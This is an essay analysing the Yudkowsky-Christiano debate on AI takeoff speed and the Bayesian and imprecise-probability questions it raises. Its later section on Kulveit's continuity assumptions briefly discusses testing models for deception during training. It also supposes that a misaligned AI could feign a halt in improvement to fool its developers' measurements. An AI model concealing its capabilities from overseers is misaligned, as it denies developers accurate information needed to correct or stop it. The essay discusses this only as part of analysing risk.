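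A result can fit the trend and still surprise nearly everyone if hardly anyone was following the trend, as seems to have happened with the 2015 version of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero did depart from the trend, which Christiano attributed to a sudden increase in investment. A single programmer had written most of Zen, one of the leading earlier programs, while DeepMind had a large team and Google's computers. Christiano expects progress to jump when a neglected problem suddenly receives serious investment. But he argued that firms will have spent trillions of dollars on AI by the time it can transform the world, so nobody will be able to cause another jump this way.

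Yudkowsky did not dispute that there would be money, but he questioned what it would be spent on. Companies were already spending billions on software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but nobody else had a team like DeepMind's building a similar system. Similarly, people spent heavily on transport before the Wright brothers flew, but not on aeroplanes. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's notion of a secret, something important that people could find out but few believe. He said Christiano's view rules out a secret on the way to powerful AI, because it implies that nobody will spend $1 billion on the crucial approach before somebody else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thought such a well-explored path was possible but would be a big change from AI research at the time. He thought Christiano needed to explain how he knew that change was coming.

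This is the best objection in the debate to the investment argument. A commenter on LessWrong sharpened it by asking what counts as a field. Many people may work on AI while few work on the technique that matters, and after a sudden takeoff someone could still say that progress had been smooth everywhere except in one neglected area. Christiano replied that a new technique usually starts out worse than the old one and improves faster. Early cars were poor substitutes for horses, and digital computers and solar power also took years to become competitive. In a field that people care about, they notice such a technique and invest in it before it takes the lead, so observers can see it catching up. This answer is reasonable if the technique is visibly mediocre for a few years, but outsiders would have little to extrapolate from if it caught up within months inside a single laboratory.

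Christiano's explanation also applies beyond Go. If jumps are possible because of neglect, they should get smaller as spending on AI grows, and he said he expected this.

### Trying to bet on Codex

OpenAI had just introduced Codex, a language model that writes computer code. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared one day at a surprisingly high level. Christiano considered it a radically better demonstration than any before it, but still close to useless. He predicted that its income would quickly reach a modest level below $10 million a year, then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He said he might accept a bet in which Christiano took smooth development and he took "literally anything else but that".

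This bet doesn't test for jumps. Suppose Christiano forecast that income would start at $8 million and double every year, reaching $256 million after five years. Yudkowsky would win if income leapt to $10 billion, but also if it stayed at $8 million, which would show only that Christiano had been too optimistic about the market. Yudkowsky's side of the bet, "anything else", is a catch-all hypothesis, so the bet would have measured how accurately Christiano could forecast one product.

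Christiano therefore wanted to set a threshold, so that one of them could bet on income ending up above it and the other below. A big jump in value would surprise him, but he doubted that he would be more surprised than Yudkowsky by a product that failed to make money. Yudkowsky proposed ignoring stagnation and asking whether the income looked smooth or jumpy, but they found problems with that too. Programmers take time to adopt a tool, so income could rise gradually even if the tool had improved abruptly. Competition could also keep prices down and hide large gains in usefulness. They never agreed on a fair way to measure jumpiness.

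Other proposals failed for similar reasons. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would pass through the range of human ability faster and faster, as it had in Go compared with chess, but he expected Christiano to extend the same trend from the same record. Cotra suggested choosing a basket of benchmarks and betting on how many would improve faster than the growth in model size implied. This fit Yudkowsky's claim that some trend will break upwards although nobody can say which, and he agreed that his view implied more such breaks than Christiano's. But he would not name a figure, saying "I don't think I know numbers." He thought that if they set the terms by looking at how often trends had broken before, they would both arrive at much the same number.

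Yudkowsky also held back because he believed that models like GPT-3 would need a substantial design change, beyond more layers and data, before they really understood what was going on. He did not want to say which changes might do it, in case somebody tried them. Christiano listed several possible changes and asked which were large. Yudkowsky called some of them large, but developers had already tried a few of these and gained only a little. Counting large changes would therefore not distinguish their views either.

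The size of the gains looked more promising. Christiano proposed measuring a new idea by the extra computing power that would bring the same improvement. When the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, appeared in 2017, it improved English-to-German translation as much as a roughly hundredfold increase in computing power would have, and English-to-French translation as much as a roughly tenfold increase. Christiano did not expect gains that large to keep coming, and within a few years even a fourfold gain from one clever idea would surprise him very much. Yudkowsky expected more gains as big as the transformer's. This was a disagreement about the near future, but they had not settled how to treat an idea that helps only slightly at first and becomes ten times as efficient after two years of refinement. Christiano saw such refinement as the normal way technology improves.

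Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to giving rival probabilities on a question in mathematics. Christiano gave a one in three chance that a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before world output was growing steadily at 7 percent a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a machine proof before the end of the world at 40 percent if the world ended within about five years, and 65 percent if it ended later. He doubted that AI would raise growth to 7 percent before the end, so his probability for Christiano's question would have been only a little lower. A proof made with AI came in November 2026, when growth was still about 3 percent. Given their probabilities, this favours Yudkowsky by a factor of at most two. Christiano had also said that such a proof would not surprise him much, because it was unclear how closely formal mathematics is tied to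 economically useful work.

The timing of their predictions made it harder to agree on a bet. Christiano could win a bet on economic growth years before a takeoff, whereas Yudkowsky's distinctive predictions concerned the takeoff itself, and by then there might be nobody left to pay him. Yudkowsky did say that a single AI project costing more than $50 billion would be slight evidence for Christiano's view, and that one costing $10 trillion would be much stronger evidence. He could not find an equally early event that would clearly count in his own favour. The two made no bet in these conversations, though they later agreed on one about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

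Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's repeated claims of past success. Yudkowsky had said that people who reason like Christiano were caught unprepared by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Christiano answered that anyone who wants credit for predicting events has to say beforehand what they expect. He could accept that they disagreed only about the final stage and expected the same things until then, but in that case nothing that had happened so far could favour Yudkowsky's view over his own.

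That is correct, and it applies to Christiano too. If Yudkowsky also expected ordinary years before takeoff, those years are no evidence against his account of it. The lack of earlier predictions does not make the account false either, but it means that support for the account has to come almost entirely from the argument about mechanism.

### What Yudkowsky asserted and what he left open

Yudkowsky was most confident about explosive self-improvement in AI well above the best human minds. In 2021, as in 2013, he used John von Neumann to mark an upper bound on the intelligence required. He thought an AI clearly beyond von Neumann, with access to its own code and the ability to test changes on copies of itself, would improve itself explosively unless its designers had found a way to make it hold back. He was less sure about lower levels. People less brilliant than von Neumann might manage it,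 and so might an AI that was in some ways duller than a human but easier to modify. He warned readers not to take this uncertainty to mean he knew that AI must far surpass humans first.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds work on AI risk, pictured this as a pit in the space of possible minds. An AI that gets close enough to the edge falls in, and its abilities then grow catastrophically fast. In Tallinn's paraphrase, Yudkowsky is uncertain about the shape of the edge but has "no reason to rule out that it's very sharp". Tallinn added that there is a limit to how sharp it can be, because evolution left humans balanced right at the edge. Yudkowsky did not dispute the paraphrase. He distinguished the fall, which he considered nearly certain for an AI that goes far enough, from a possible "slide" beforehand, in which ability grows quickly as developers add computing power. He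 could infer little from his model about how fast the slide would be or whether it would lead straight over the edge.

Yudkowsky's uncertainty about the path and the timing amounts to a refusal to assume smooth progress. He did not know which technique would get there first, or whether it would come from mainstream AI research or an unusual side project. He agreed with Cotra that the climb from below human ability to far above it might take two hours or a couple of years. But Christiano could accept almost all of this. He still gave a fast takeoff a nearly one-in-three chance, and in comments after the transcripts appeared he put the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky describes at 10 to 20 percent. Since Christiano did not rule out a sudden takeoff either, the inability to rule one out cannot explain why Yudkowsky was so much more confident of disaster.

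Yudkowsky's claim about minds beyond von Neumann helps explain why he expects a sudden takeoff. It is a threshold argument, for which he names the threshold, proposes a mechanism and offers some evidence from human evolution. But it supports a discontinuity less than it first appears to, since AI could reach that level gradually, with the trend already bending upwards. A break in the trend would require either that AI cross the threshold quickly or that the threshold itself be sharp, and Yudkowsky left both questions open.

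Yudkowsky was just as firm that world output would not double over four years before the final, explosive year. By Christiano's test, the takeoff would therefore count as fast, but Yudkowsky's main reason was that governments and companies would refuse most of what AI offered, which has little to do with a jump in AI. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the time went on getting permission to sell it. AI that could build houses would face the same laws that stop people from building them. He therefore expected output to stay close to its usual trend until an AI no longer needed the human economy. Christiano replied that growth could come from factories, robots, solar panels and computer chips, which face fewer obstacles, and that every country was unlikely to turn them down. On this point Yudkowsky was extending a smooth curve, and Cotra remarked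 that he might not expect much more jumpiness in the technology itself than Christiano did.

The transcripts also contain something like a prior in favor of jumps. Yudkowsky said that he did not rely much on base rates, but he kept returning to the Wright brothers, Bitcoin, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 as examples of how technology normally advances, and he thought arguments for gradual change tend to fail in practice. He also cited Steve Jobs, who by his account had looked for a successor 90 percent as good and found nobody. A belief that the world is generally jumpier than others suppose does not need a theory of intelligence, and it has consequences every year, in every field. Cotra's basket of benchmarks would have tested it within two or three years. Yudkowsky's reluctance to name a number matters most here, because without one his examples show only that jumps happen, which Christiano had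 never denied.

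## What probabilities follow from declining to assume smoothness

Yudkowsky would not name a number, but a critic could try to work one out for him. A takeoff will either be continuous or not, so the two probabilities must add up to one. A forecaster who cuts the chance of a continuous takeoff from 90 percent to 50 has therefore raised the chance of a discontinuous one from 10 percent to 50. On this reasoning, declining to assume continuity amounts to assigning a large prior probability to a jump.

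The arithmetic is correct, but a jump is only one alternative to continuity. Progress can also stall, fall behind the trend or become so erratic that no line fits it. The 40 points taken from continuity are divided among all of these outcomes, and the subtraction doesn't determine how much of that probability belongs to a jump. Yudkowsky's suggested side of the Codex bet was just as broad.

The critic can do better by considering only the cases in which a takeoff happens. Suppose a forecaster gives 50 percent to progress on the trend, 30 percent to a permanent stall and 20 percent to a jump, and expects a takeoff in every case except the stall. Given a takeoff, the chance of a jump rises from 20 percent to 20/70, or about 29 percent, which is still well short of 50. To show that the forecaster favours a jump, the critic would have to establish that she has ruled out nearly everything else.

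### A hypothesis that nobody has stated

Besides a prior, Bayes' theorem needs two likelihoods, which are the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon illustrates this in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* with a factory where a new machine makes 5,000 can openers a day, 1 percent of them defective, and an old machine makes 1,000, 3 percent of them defective. The new machine therefore makes 50 defective can openers and the old one makes 30, so a defective one picked at random came from the new machine with probability 5/8.

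The calculation works because any can opener that didn't come from the new machine came from the old one, whose defect rate is known. Suppose instead that the other 1,000 came from several machines that nobody had inspected. The prior for the new machine would still be 5/6, but the probability that a defective can opener came from it could be almost anything. It would be 98 percent if the uninspected machines spoil one can opener in a thousand, and 14 percent if they spoil 30 percent.

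"Progress will not be smooth" resembles the uninspected machines. It is what the philosopher Abner Shimony called a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the stated theories is true. The statistician George Barnard had pointed out the underlying problem to his colleague Leonard Savage in an exchange published in 1962 and excerpted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and Barnard thought nobody can ever list every hypothesis that might explain some data. The catch-all completes the list, but its likelihood is an average over all the theories it contains, including those nobody has thought of, weighted by their probabilities. Salmon calls this likelihood "totally intractable" because estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science.

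His best example comes from optics. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists argued over whether light consists of waves or particles. In 1831 David Brewster, who favoured particles, pointed out dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases. Neither theory could explain why a gas would block one exact colour and let through others almost identical to it. The explanation involved the structure of atoms and helped overthrow classical physics around 1900. Someone who had bet on "neither" in 1831 would have been right, but could not have used that belief to predict the dark lines or anything else.

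Cases like this led Shimony to recommend giving the catch-all a fairly high prior and the theories scientists have proposed fairly low ones. This is good support for withheld continuity. Nobody has a tested theory of how ability grows as AI improves itself, so it is reasonable to reserve a lot of probability for accounts nobody has given yet. But the same modesty applies to Yudkowsky's threshold argument, which is also a proposed theory. A forecaster who follows Shimony should therefore be less confident in Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views than each of them is in his own.

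Salmon avoids the intractable likelihood by comparing only definite theories. For two theories T₁ and T₂ and evidence E,

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)].

The catch-all does not appear in this equation, so its likelihood no longer matters. But the result compares the two theories only with each other. Evidence could make continuity a hundred times as probable as a particular theory of a jump and still leave both less probable than the catch-all.

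When someone proposes a new theory, a forecaster can take its prior from the catch-all's share. Suppose she gives 50 percent to continuity, 10 percent to a threshold argument and 40 percent to a catch-all for everything else, and then hears a new account of how progress might jump. If she gives it 15 percent, the catch-all falls to 25 percent, and continuity remains five times as probable as the threshold argument. The 40 percent does not count as belief in a jump until she hears a definite account or adopts a general view about how often jumps happen.

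### Why ignorance does not mean one half

A forecaster with no reason to prefer any possibility might give them all the same probability. This rule is called the principle of indifference, and it works well for dice because the six faces are alike. For takeoff, the probability of a jump depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities, even if she learns nothing new about AI. If the options are smooth progress and a jump, a jump gets one half. If she adds stagnation, it gets one third. If she then splits jumps into those caused by extra hardware, by a new algorithm and by self-improvement, the list has five entries and jumps get three fifths.

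Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives a purer case. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? The situation has no obvious symmetry, so the principle of indifference doesn't give a clear answer. Listing the possibilities as "toothpaste or not" suggests one half, listing them as "toothpaste, jellyfish or something else" suggests one third, and we have no better reason to use one list than the other.

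The problem is worse for quantities. In Cotra's summary of the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano says "no way" to a takeoff of two hours and finds two years likely, while Yudkowsky says "who knows" to the whole range in between. The probability this implies for a takeoff of less than a week depends on how a forecaster spreads probability over that range. If every hour is equally likely to be the end point, the probability is about 1 percent. If each doubling of the duration is equally likely, it is about 49 percent. (Yudkowsky's "antiprediction" of 2008 relied on a scale of this second kind.) If the forecaster instead spreads the probability evenly over speeds, defined as one divided by duration, it is about 99 percent.

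According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* uses this kind of conflict to argue that a single probability function cannot express suspended judgment. Someone with no opinion about a quantity should have none about its inverse, but spreading probability evenly over one spreads it unevenly over the other. The encyclopedia mentions a real pair of such quantities from climate science, the time that ice stays in a cloud and the speed at which it falls.

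In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano sometimes argued as if they could count possibilities. Yudkowsky described smooth progress as one particular curve among many and accused Christiano of "asking for a specific miracle". Christiano said he expected AI to develop like early computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, rockets, cars, trains, factories, solar panels and genome sequencing, and that Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons. Smooth progress is one item on Yudkowsky's list of possible curves but describes nearly everything on Christiano's list of technologies, so each list makes the other person's theory look strange and specific.

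One defence of the principle is that the choice of categories already reflects some evidence. A forecaster may divide outcomes into stagnation, trend and jump because those cases have mattered before. That is reasonable, but the same experience usually shows that the cases are not equally common. Historical base rates, for example, are a reason to give a jump a probability of less than a third in an ordinary year. Forecasters should use this information if they have it, and without it they have no grounds for preferring one set of categories to another.

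### Five ordinary years and a jump

This example uses invented numbers to show how evidence affects the different positions. Each year, AI progress stagnates, stays on trend or jumps, with the following probabilities under three views.

| View | Stagnates | On trend | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Open | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Threshold, before AI reaches it | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
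| Threshold, afterwards | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Suppose progress stays on trend for five years. The probability of this is 0.90⁵, or about 0.59, under the continuity view and (1/3)⁵, or about 0.004, under the open view, so the five years favour continuity by about 143 to 1. Now suppose a jump comes in the sixth year. Its probability was one in three under the open view and one in fifty under the continuity view, so the ratio falls by a factor of almost 17, to about 8.6 to 1. A second jump in the seventh year would put the open view ahead by nearly 2 to 1.

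This shows how quickly a confident view can lose its lead. But one jump need not refute continuity if that view had a long record of success and allowed for an occasional exception. A stagnant sixth year would also have helped the open view, though less, by cutting the confident view's lead to about 34 to 1. That wouldn't be a success for people who expect jumps, because progress would have fallen below the trend instead of rising above it.

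The five ordinary years don't count against the threshold view, because it assigns them the same probabilities as the continuity view. If AI then passes the stated threshold and progress jumps, the odds shift by a factor of 25 towards the threshold view. If progress stays on trend after the threshold, the odds of the threshold view relative to the continuity view halve each year, a 32-fold drop after five years. A jump before the threshold would not favour either view, since both assign it the same low probability.

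Copernicus's supporters could defend their theory in much the same way. If the earth circles the sun, the stars should seem to shift a little over the year, but the best observers of the sixteenth century saw no shift. Copernicans could answer that the stars were too far away for the shift to be noticeable, in which case their theory predicts that observers would see none. Salmon points out that such a defense must then be justified in the prior, because the extra assumption has to be plausible too, and at the time distances that large seemed absurd. The stars really are that far away, so a theory can be right even when it needs an assumption that looks like an excuse. Similarly, placing the threshold beyond present AI protects the threshold view from the evidence so far, but its proponent must then give an independent reason for putting it there.

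A threshold view that is vague about the date also loses ground to continuity while progress stays on trend, though more slowly than the open view does. Suppose its proponent thinks AI is equally likely to cross the threshold in any of the next twenty years, and expects the crossing to bring an immediate jump. After five years on trend, a quarter of the possible dates have passed without a jump, so the evidence favors continuity over this view by 4 to 3. After fifteen years, it favors continuity by 4 to 1.

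The open view deserves more suspicion than the threshold view, because it is a poor model of ignorance. Someone who holds it gives a jump one chance in three next year, and would still do so after fifty years on trend. That amounts to certainty that progress works like a fair three-sided die. Someone who didn't know the odds would learn from each year. One simple method is to start as if each outcome had already happened once, add each new year to the count, and use each outcome's share of the count as its probability. If every year is ordinary, the probability of an ordinary year starts at 1/3 and then rises to 2/4, 3/5, 4/6 and 5/7, so five ordinary years in a row have a probability of 1/21.

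Against this learner, the five years favour continuity by only about 12 to 1. The learner now gives the sixth year a 3/4 probability of staying on trend and a 1/8 probability of a jump. If it does jump, the ratio falls to about 2 to 1. The original 143 is therefore the product of two factors of about 12, one from starting without an expectation of continuity and the other from not learning from the five years.

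So Christiano's complaint that someone who says "who knows, could be anything" should be surprised by each boring year is correct about the open view and partly correct about the learner. But it doesn't apply to a pure catch-all, which gives an ordinary year no particular probability. After five ordinary years, an alternative that gave each one 60 percent would be behind continuity by 7.6 to 1, and one that gave each 80 percent would be behind by only 1.8 to 1. The catch-all contains both, along with theories that gave ordinary years more than continuity's 90 percent. A critic therefore can't calculate how much the five years count against withheld continuity until its holder says more than "I don't assume that progress will be smooth".

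### A range instead of a number

The best formal defence of withholding is the theory of imprecise probability, which represents a person's opinion by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee. Each member has an exact probability for everything, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' probabilities for a jump run from 20 to 70 percent, the person believes the chance is between 20 and 70 percent and has no further opinion about it.

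A single probability cannot show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has seen a fair coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses should give heads a probability of one half. Someone handed a coin of unknown bias might also say one half, but only because they have no reason to favour either side. Imprecise probability can represent the first opinion as exactly 50 percent and the second as a range from 0 to 100 percent.

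Defenders of exact probabilities answer that the difference appears when new evidence arrives, since one more toss hardly changes the first person's opinion but may change the second's a great deal. The learner in the example above also has an exact and easily changed opinion, so this answer covers much of what people mean by an open mind about takeoff. However, the learner had to start by listing three outcomes and treating them equally, and choosing the list was the original difficulty.

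A forecaster who gives a range of probabilities also makes different choices from one who gives 50 percent, which helps show whether declining to assume continuity is a jump prior under another name. Suppose one ticket pays $10 if AI progress jumps next year, and another pays $10 if it doesn't. A forecaster who puts the chance of a jump at exactly 50 percent is indifferent between them, and adding one cent to the first will make her choose it. If her range runs from 20 to 70 percent, even an extra dollar, paid whether or not there is a jump, will not settle the choice. The first ticket is then better only if the chance of a jump is above 45 percent, and her range includes probabilities on both sides of that. Whichever ticket she takes, a small improvement to the other gives her no reason to switch.

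Evidence can narrow ranges too, within limits. Suppose a forecaster considers only the continuity view and the open view, and gives continuity between 10 and 90 percent. Five years of progress on trend would multiply every committee member's odds on continuity by 143, narrowing the range to between 94 and 99.9 percent. But if she had started with a range from 0 to 100 percent, no amount of evidence would narrow it, because members who start at 0 or 100 percent stay there, and the members in between still fill the whole range. The term for this in the literature is belief inertia.

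Peter Walley, who wrote a standard book on imprecise probability, accepted that complete ignorance should lead to this result, and noted that priors close to complete ignorance can still lead to reasonable conclusions. Other philosophers conclude that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Either way, someone who wants evidence to be able to change her mind about takeoff must start by giving continuity a definite minimum probability, even if it is only 10 percent. If she stayed completely neutral, she would avoid criticism about jumps, but she could learn nothing from the next fifty years of measurements.

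### What a range costs

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never have such a range, because there is no good rule for acting on one. His argument uses two bets on the same statement, offered one after the other. Suppose the statement is that AI progress will jump next year. Bet A loses $10 if progress jumps and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if progress jumps and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, so it seems irrational to refuse both.

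A person with a single probability never refuses both bets. Bet A is worth taking if the chance of a jump is below 60 percent, and Bet B if it is above 40 percent, so at least one is always worth taking. But suppose instead that her probability is a range from 10 to 80 percent. The expected value of Bet A then ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of Bet B from a gain of $10 to a loss of $7.50. If she can rationally refuse any bet that might have a negative expected value, she can refuse A, then B, and give up a guaranteed $5.

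Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. The bettor could act as if her probability were the midpoint of the range, 45 percent, but then she would have exact betting odds after all, and the range would serve no purpose. (In a later correction, Elga added that the midpoint rule can produce a set of bets that no exact probability would justify, which makes the rule even worse.) Refusing Bet A could instead narrow her range so that she then accepts Bet B, but by the same logic, someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a raincoat. Or she could plan to accept B if she refuses A. Elga replies that once she has refused A, B offers her exactly what it would have offered if A had never existed. If she cares only about money, he sees no reason why accepting B should be optional in one case and compulsory in the other.

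Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, answer that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that a person who holds a range of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They regard rules that permit refusing both bets as legitimate. Chandler argues that Elga has not proved his case, since one kind of rule for ranges forbids refusing both bets. Elga has accepted this, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the rule gives odd results in other problems. The encyclopedia adds that even if no satisfactory rule existed, the problem would be about how to choose, and the range might still accurately describe what the person believes.

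That last reply seems right for this question. The two bets show only that someone with a range can miss an easy profit if she judges each offer separately, not that she secretly has an exact probability or that it favours a jump. She can also see at the start, without any opinion about AI, that taking both bets gains $5 whatever happens.

The problem with ordinary betting is more serious. Like the traveller with no settled chance of rain, she can reasonably refuse to bet at most prices. Suppose her range runs from 10 to 80 percent and an opponent puts the chance of a jump at 2 percent. The opponent would sell her a ticket for $3 that pays $10 if a jump happens, and she can decline it even though they clearly disagree. Permissive rules also let her prepare for a jump as if its chance were 80 percent, or ignore it as if it were 10 percent, and call either choice consistent with her opinion.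 If she always prepares, other people can fairly ask why she keeps acting on the top of her range.

Scoring her forecasts is harder still. Simple rules can reward honesty when a forecast is exact. Under one such rule, a forecaster who reports probability *q* gets a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 60 percent expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 60 percent, 0.25 if she reports 50 and 0.28 if she reports 80, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, extend several earlier results by proving that no fixed rule does the same for ranges.

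They require that every member of the forecaster's committee expect an honest report to score at least as well as any other, and that at least one member expect it to score strictly better. If a forecaster's range is 50 to 70 percent, the committee member at 60 percent must not expect a better score from reporting exactly 60 than from reporting the range. But someone who believes exactly 60 percent must not expect a better score from reporting the range. The two reports must therefore have the same expected score at 60 percent. The same holds for every other number in every range, and the only rules that satisfy all these conditions give every forecast the same score. Such rules meet the first requirement but not the second.

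Singh and colleagues get round this with a scheme that involves chance and the person who will act on the forecast. In a simple version, the forecaster reports the two ends of her range. The decision-maker then draws a random weight, uses it to mix the two ends, acts on the resulting probability, and gives the forecaster a share of whatever the action earns. Because she does not know the weight when she reports, only an honest report of both ends serves her well for every possible draw. The scheme assumes that she will judge her own prospects using the same random mixture, so she has to accept someone else's way of choosing a single probability, which she had declined to do herself. It also needs a decision whose results arrive in time to pay her, which is a problem for any forecast about takeoff.

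Ranges can also be checked without such a scheme, though less elegantly. A forecaster could give probability ranges for many similar events, such as whether each of a hundred benchmarks will jump within a year. If she says 10 to 30 percent for each and half of them jump, her ranges were too low. If she says 1 to 99 percent for each, hardly any result could count against her, and nobody would learn anything from her forecasts.

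## 2022 to 2024: continuity as a deep assumption, and jumps in language models

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued for weeks in 2021 without moving much closer. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit offered an explanation in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). He thinks many disagreements about AI safety, including some that have little to do with takeoff, come from people's deep priors about whether the world changes gradually or in jumps. On his account, the expectations of a sudden takeoff and of a smooth one are both priors. Also in 2022, researchers reported that language models had abruptly gained certain abilities as they grew, which looked like direct evidence of jumps.

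### A step and a steep slope

Kulveit begins with pictures of two cliffs. The first is a step function, which jumps from one value to a higher one. The second is a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance, although it passes through every height on the way up. He cares about whether working systems exist at the levels in between, which is a different question from whether progress follows the trend. Ten years of AI progress in a month would be far above the trend, but Kulveit could still call it a slope.

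People who think in steps, he argues, sort AI systems into two classes. Systems before the step are narrow, bad at deception, and too weak to kill everyone or to help with alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend. Systems after it are general, strong enough to do both, and able to deceive people undetected. In their view, little that researchers learn from the first class applies to the second. If progress were a slope instead, there would also be systems somewhat better than humans in one field but still bad at planning a catastrophe, and systems inclined to deceive but clumsy at it.

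Kulveit values these intermediate systems because they would give people more than one attempt at alignment. Researchers could align an AI about as capable as themselves, then use it to help align a slightly stronger successor. He imagines a developer who repeatedly tests a large model during its training, using tasks designed to reveal deception. If ability rises continuously, the model will not go from very bad at deception to unstoppable in one training step, so the developer should at some point have a model that tries to deceive and fails. Such a model would be useful for experiments and would persuade more people of the danger. He adds that continuity does not solve alignment. Even if developers aligned each system almost perfectly, people could still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

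This benefit also depends on the order in which abilities arrive. One commenter described a smooth climb with two thresholds, one where an AI could kill everyone and one where people with AI help could prevent any AI from doing so. The commenter read Yudkowsky as claiming that the dangerous threshold comes first, but progress could be smooth in either order. Kulveit hoped that no single AI would ever cross the dangerous threshold, much as the economy can grow without anyone owning all of it. Even if people must at some point succeed on the first try, they could learn from earlier failures. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes Christiano complaining that Yudkowsky often blurs the distinction between having to succeed on the first try and being unable to learn from earlier failures.

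On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Continuity Assumptions* pointed out that developers don't build an AI for every point on the curve. They move in steps, such as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and the number of intermediate systems depends on how large those steps are. Suppose that AI becomes useful for alignment research at 100 on some index and dangerous at 200. If each new system is 10 percent better than the last, a developer at 100 will build seven more systems before one passes 200. If each is two and a half times as good, the next system will already be dangerous.

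### From preschool to superintelligence in a day

A commenter asked Kulveit whether a true jump differs in practice from a continuous 24-hour climb from a preschool child's intelligence to superintelligence. Kulveit said it does, because an AI that could climb so fast would probably have had predecessors that already learned quickly and could do many things, so the world would look different from today's. Kulveit added that the developer controls how long the AI trains, and could slow or stop the climb with fast enough oversight.

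The commenter then made the example more specific. Someone thinks of a radically new learning algorithm tomorrow and starts a training run, and the AI goes from random behaviour to preschool level on the first day and to superintelligence on the second. The commenter didn't consider this realistic, but thought it met Kulveit's definition while providing none of the benefits he had listed. Kulveit's first answer no longer applied, because the new algorithm has no capable predecessors. He relied instead on his second, that continuing past roughly human level is still the developer's choice, and a sensible developer would notice and stop. Asked why anyone would have such oversight, he suggested that an earlier, smaller AI disaster might have taught people that the technology is dangerous.

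His second answer works only if someone is measuring often enough. Suppose ability rises a thousandfold in the 24 hours. An automatic test every hour would record increases of about a third each time and could halt the run after the first few. Staff who checked once a day would find a system a thousand times as capable as the one they had left. Another commenter made the general point that a continuous change is in practice a jump if it finishes within one "OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. By this standard, the same takeoff could be gradual for a shutdown program that reacts in seconds and sudden for a legislature that needs a year to pass a law.

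Frequent tests might also fail. One reply suggested that a misaligned AI could pretend to have stopped improving at about human level while it kept getting stronger. Its ability to deceive would have risen smoothly, but the developer's measurements would not show the rise.

The first commenter expected the climb to take a year or two, and thought people would waste that time because the safety problems would have no easy solutions and competition would prevent a pause. Kulveit thought there was still a decent chance of stopping near human level, because AI might become alarmingly good at manipulating people before it reached general human ability, and this could frighten them into acting. Both expected intermediate systems in this case, so their remaining disagreement was about how people would respond.

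A third objection was mathematical. The long-run result of a continuous process can change abruptly as a parameter varies. In Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, for example, the expected neutron population after any fixed number of generations changes smoothly as the multiplication factor *k* rises through 1, but the eventual outcome switches from dying out to growing without limit. A plot of the eventual outcome against *k* therefore has a true step, even though the population changes smoothly over time. Kulveit's contrast, like a claim about trends, needs a specified variable and time scale.

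### Are there two deep priors?

Bensinger replied to the essay by quoting Soares and Yudkowsky. He said both expect some measure of AI progress to look smooth in hindsight, but doubt that it will be the measure with the most practical impact or that anyone can identify it beforehand. Yudkowsky had written that the arrival of artificial general intelligence is "just a Thing That Happens" and not part of a great trend. He predicted that if anybody survives, someone will fit a hyperbola to the events, including those of the last three years, and announce that nothing departed from the trend. He compared the arrival to the Wright brothers' first flight, which historians can fit into a long story about travel or industry, although that story would have done little to help anyone predict the flight.

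Kulveit answered that he could just as easily expect some curves to jump in dimensions that nobody cares about. The argument was over the dimensions that matter, and he took the quotations to confirm that Yudkowsky expects a big discontinuity there. That reading is only partly right. In his remark about a thing that happens, Yudkowsky denies that earlier events tell us much about how general AI will arrive, which is a refusal to assume continuity. His expectation that it will arrive explosively comes from his threshold argument, and a person could accept the remark without accepting that argument.

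The two supposed priors also differ in how much they claim. In the essay, continuity covers many variables, including the generality of an AI's reasoning and the speed of takeoff. To doubt that all of them will change gradually, a person needs to doubt only one. If five important variables each have a 90 percent chance of changing smoothly, and they are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Someone who thinks each variable is very likely to change smoothly should therefore still give a 41 percent chance to at least one jump. (If the variables move together, as Kulveit suspects people's assumptions about them do, the chance of a jump could be as low as 10 percent.) This person would doubt that continuity holds everywhere without having a prior in favour of jumps.

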